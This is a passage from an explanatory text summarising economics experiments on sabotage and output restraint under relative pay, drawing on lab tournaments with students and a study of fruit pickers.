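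Sabotage in the main version averaged 11.0 under competitive pay and 5.7 under fixed pay, where it cost the saboteur money and could not win a prize. The model predicts none under fixed pay. Some students may have enjoyed doing harm or been retaliating for earlier rounds. The neutral wording of the instructions, which called the two choices A and B, may also have contributed. When the experimenters described the setting as a workplace and used the word "sabotage", the average under fixed pay fell to 2.3.

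Contestants may sabotage each other even without prize money. Chowdhury and Gürtler report another experiment in which participants earned a fixed wage but learned how they ranked, and some still paid to damage others' results. This supports Oesterheld's concern that an unofficial ranking could restore the incentive to harm opponents.

### Fruit pickers who held back

Relative pay can also reduce output without sabotage. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied a fruit farm that first paid workers according to their productivity relative to their co-workers, then switched to a fixed rate per unit picked. Under relative pay, anyone who picked faster lowered the others' earnings. The average worker's productivity was at least 50% higher under the fixed rate.

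The study attributes the difference to the pickers holding back under relative pay, not to harm. They gave some weight to the losses their effort would cause others, the opposite of the spite that relative scoring can reward. Holding back together also suited them, because if everyone slows down in proportion, relative productivity and pay stay the same. But a single worker who sped up would gain at the others' expense.

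Workers showed this restraint only when they could observe one another. If their only motive had been concern for their co-workers, they should have held back unobserved as well, so they probably also feared how the others would react. Harbring and Irlenbusch saw no comparable agreement to work less, even when they let students exchange messages. They suggest this was because the employer could read every message.
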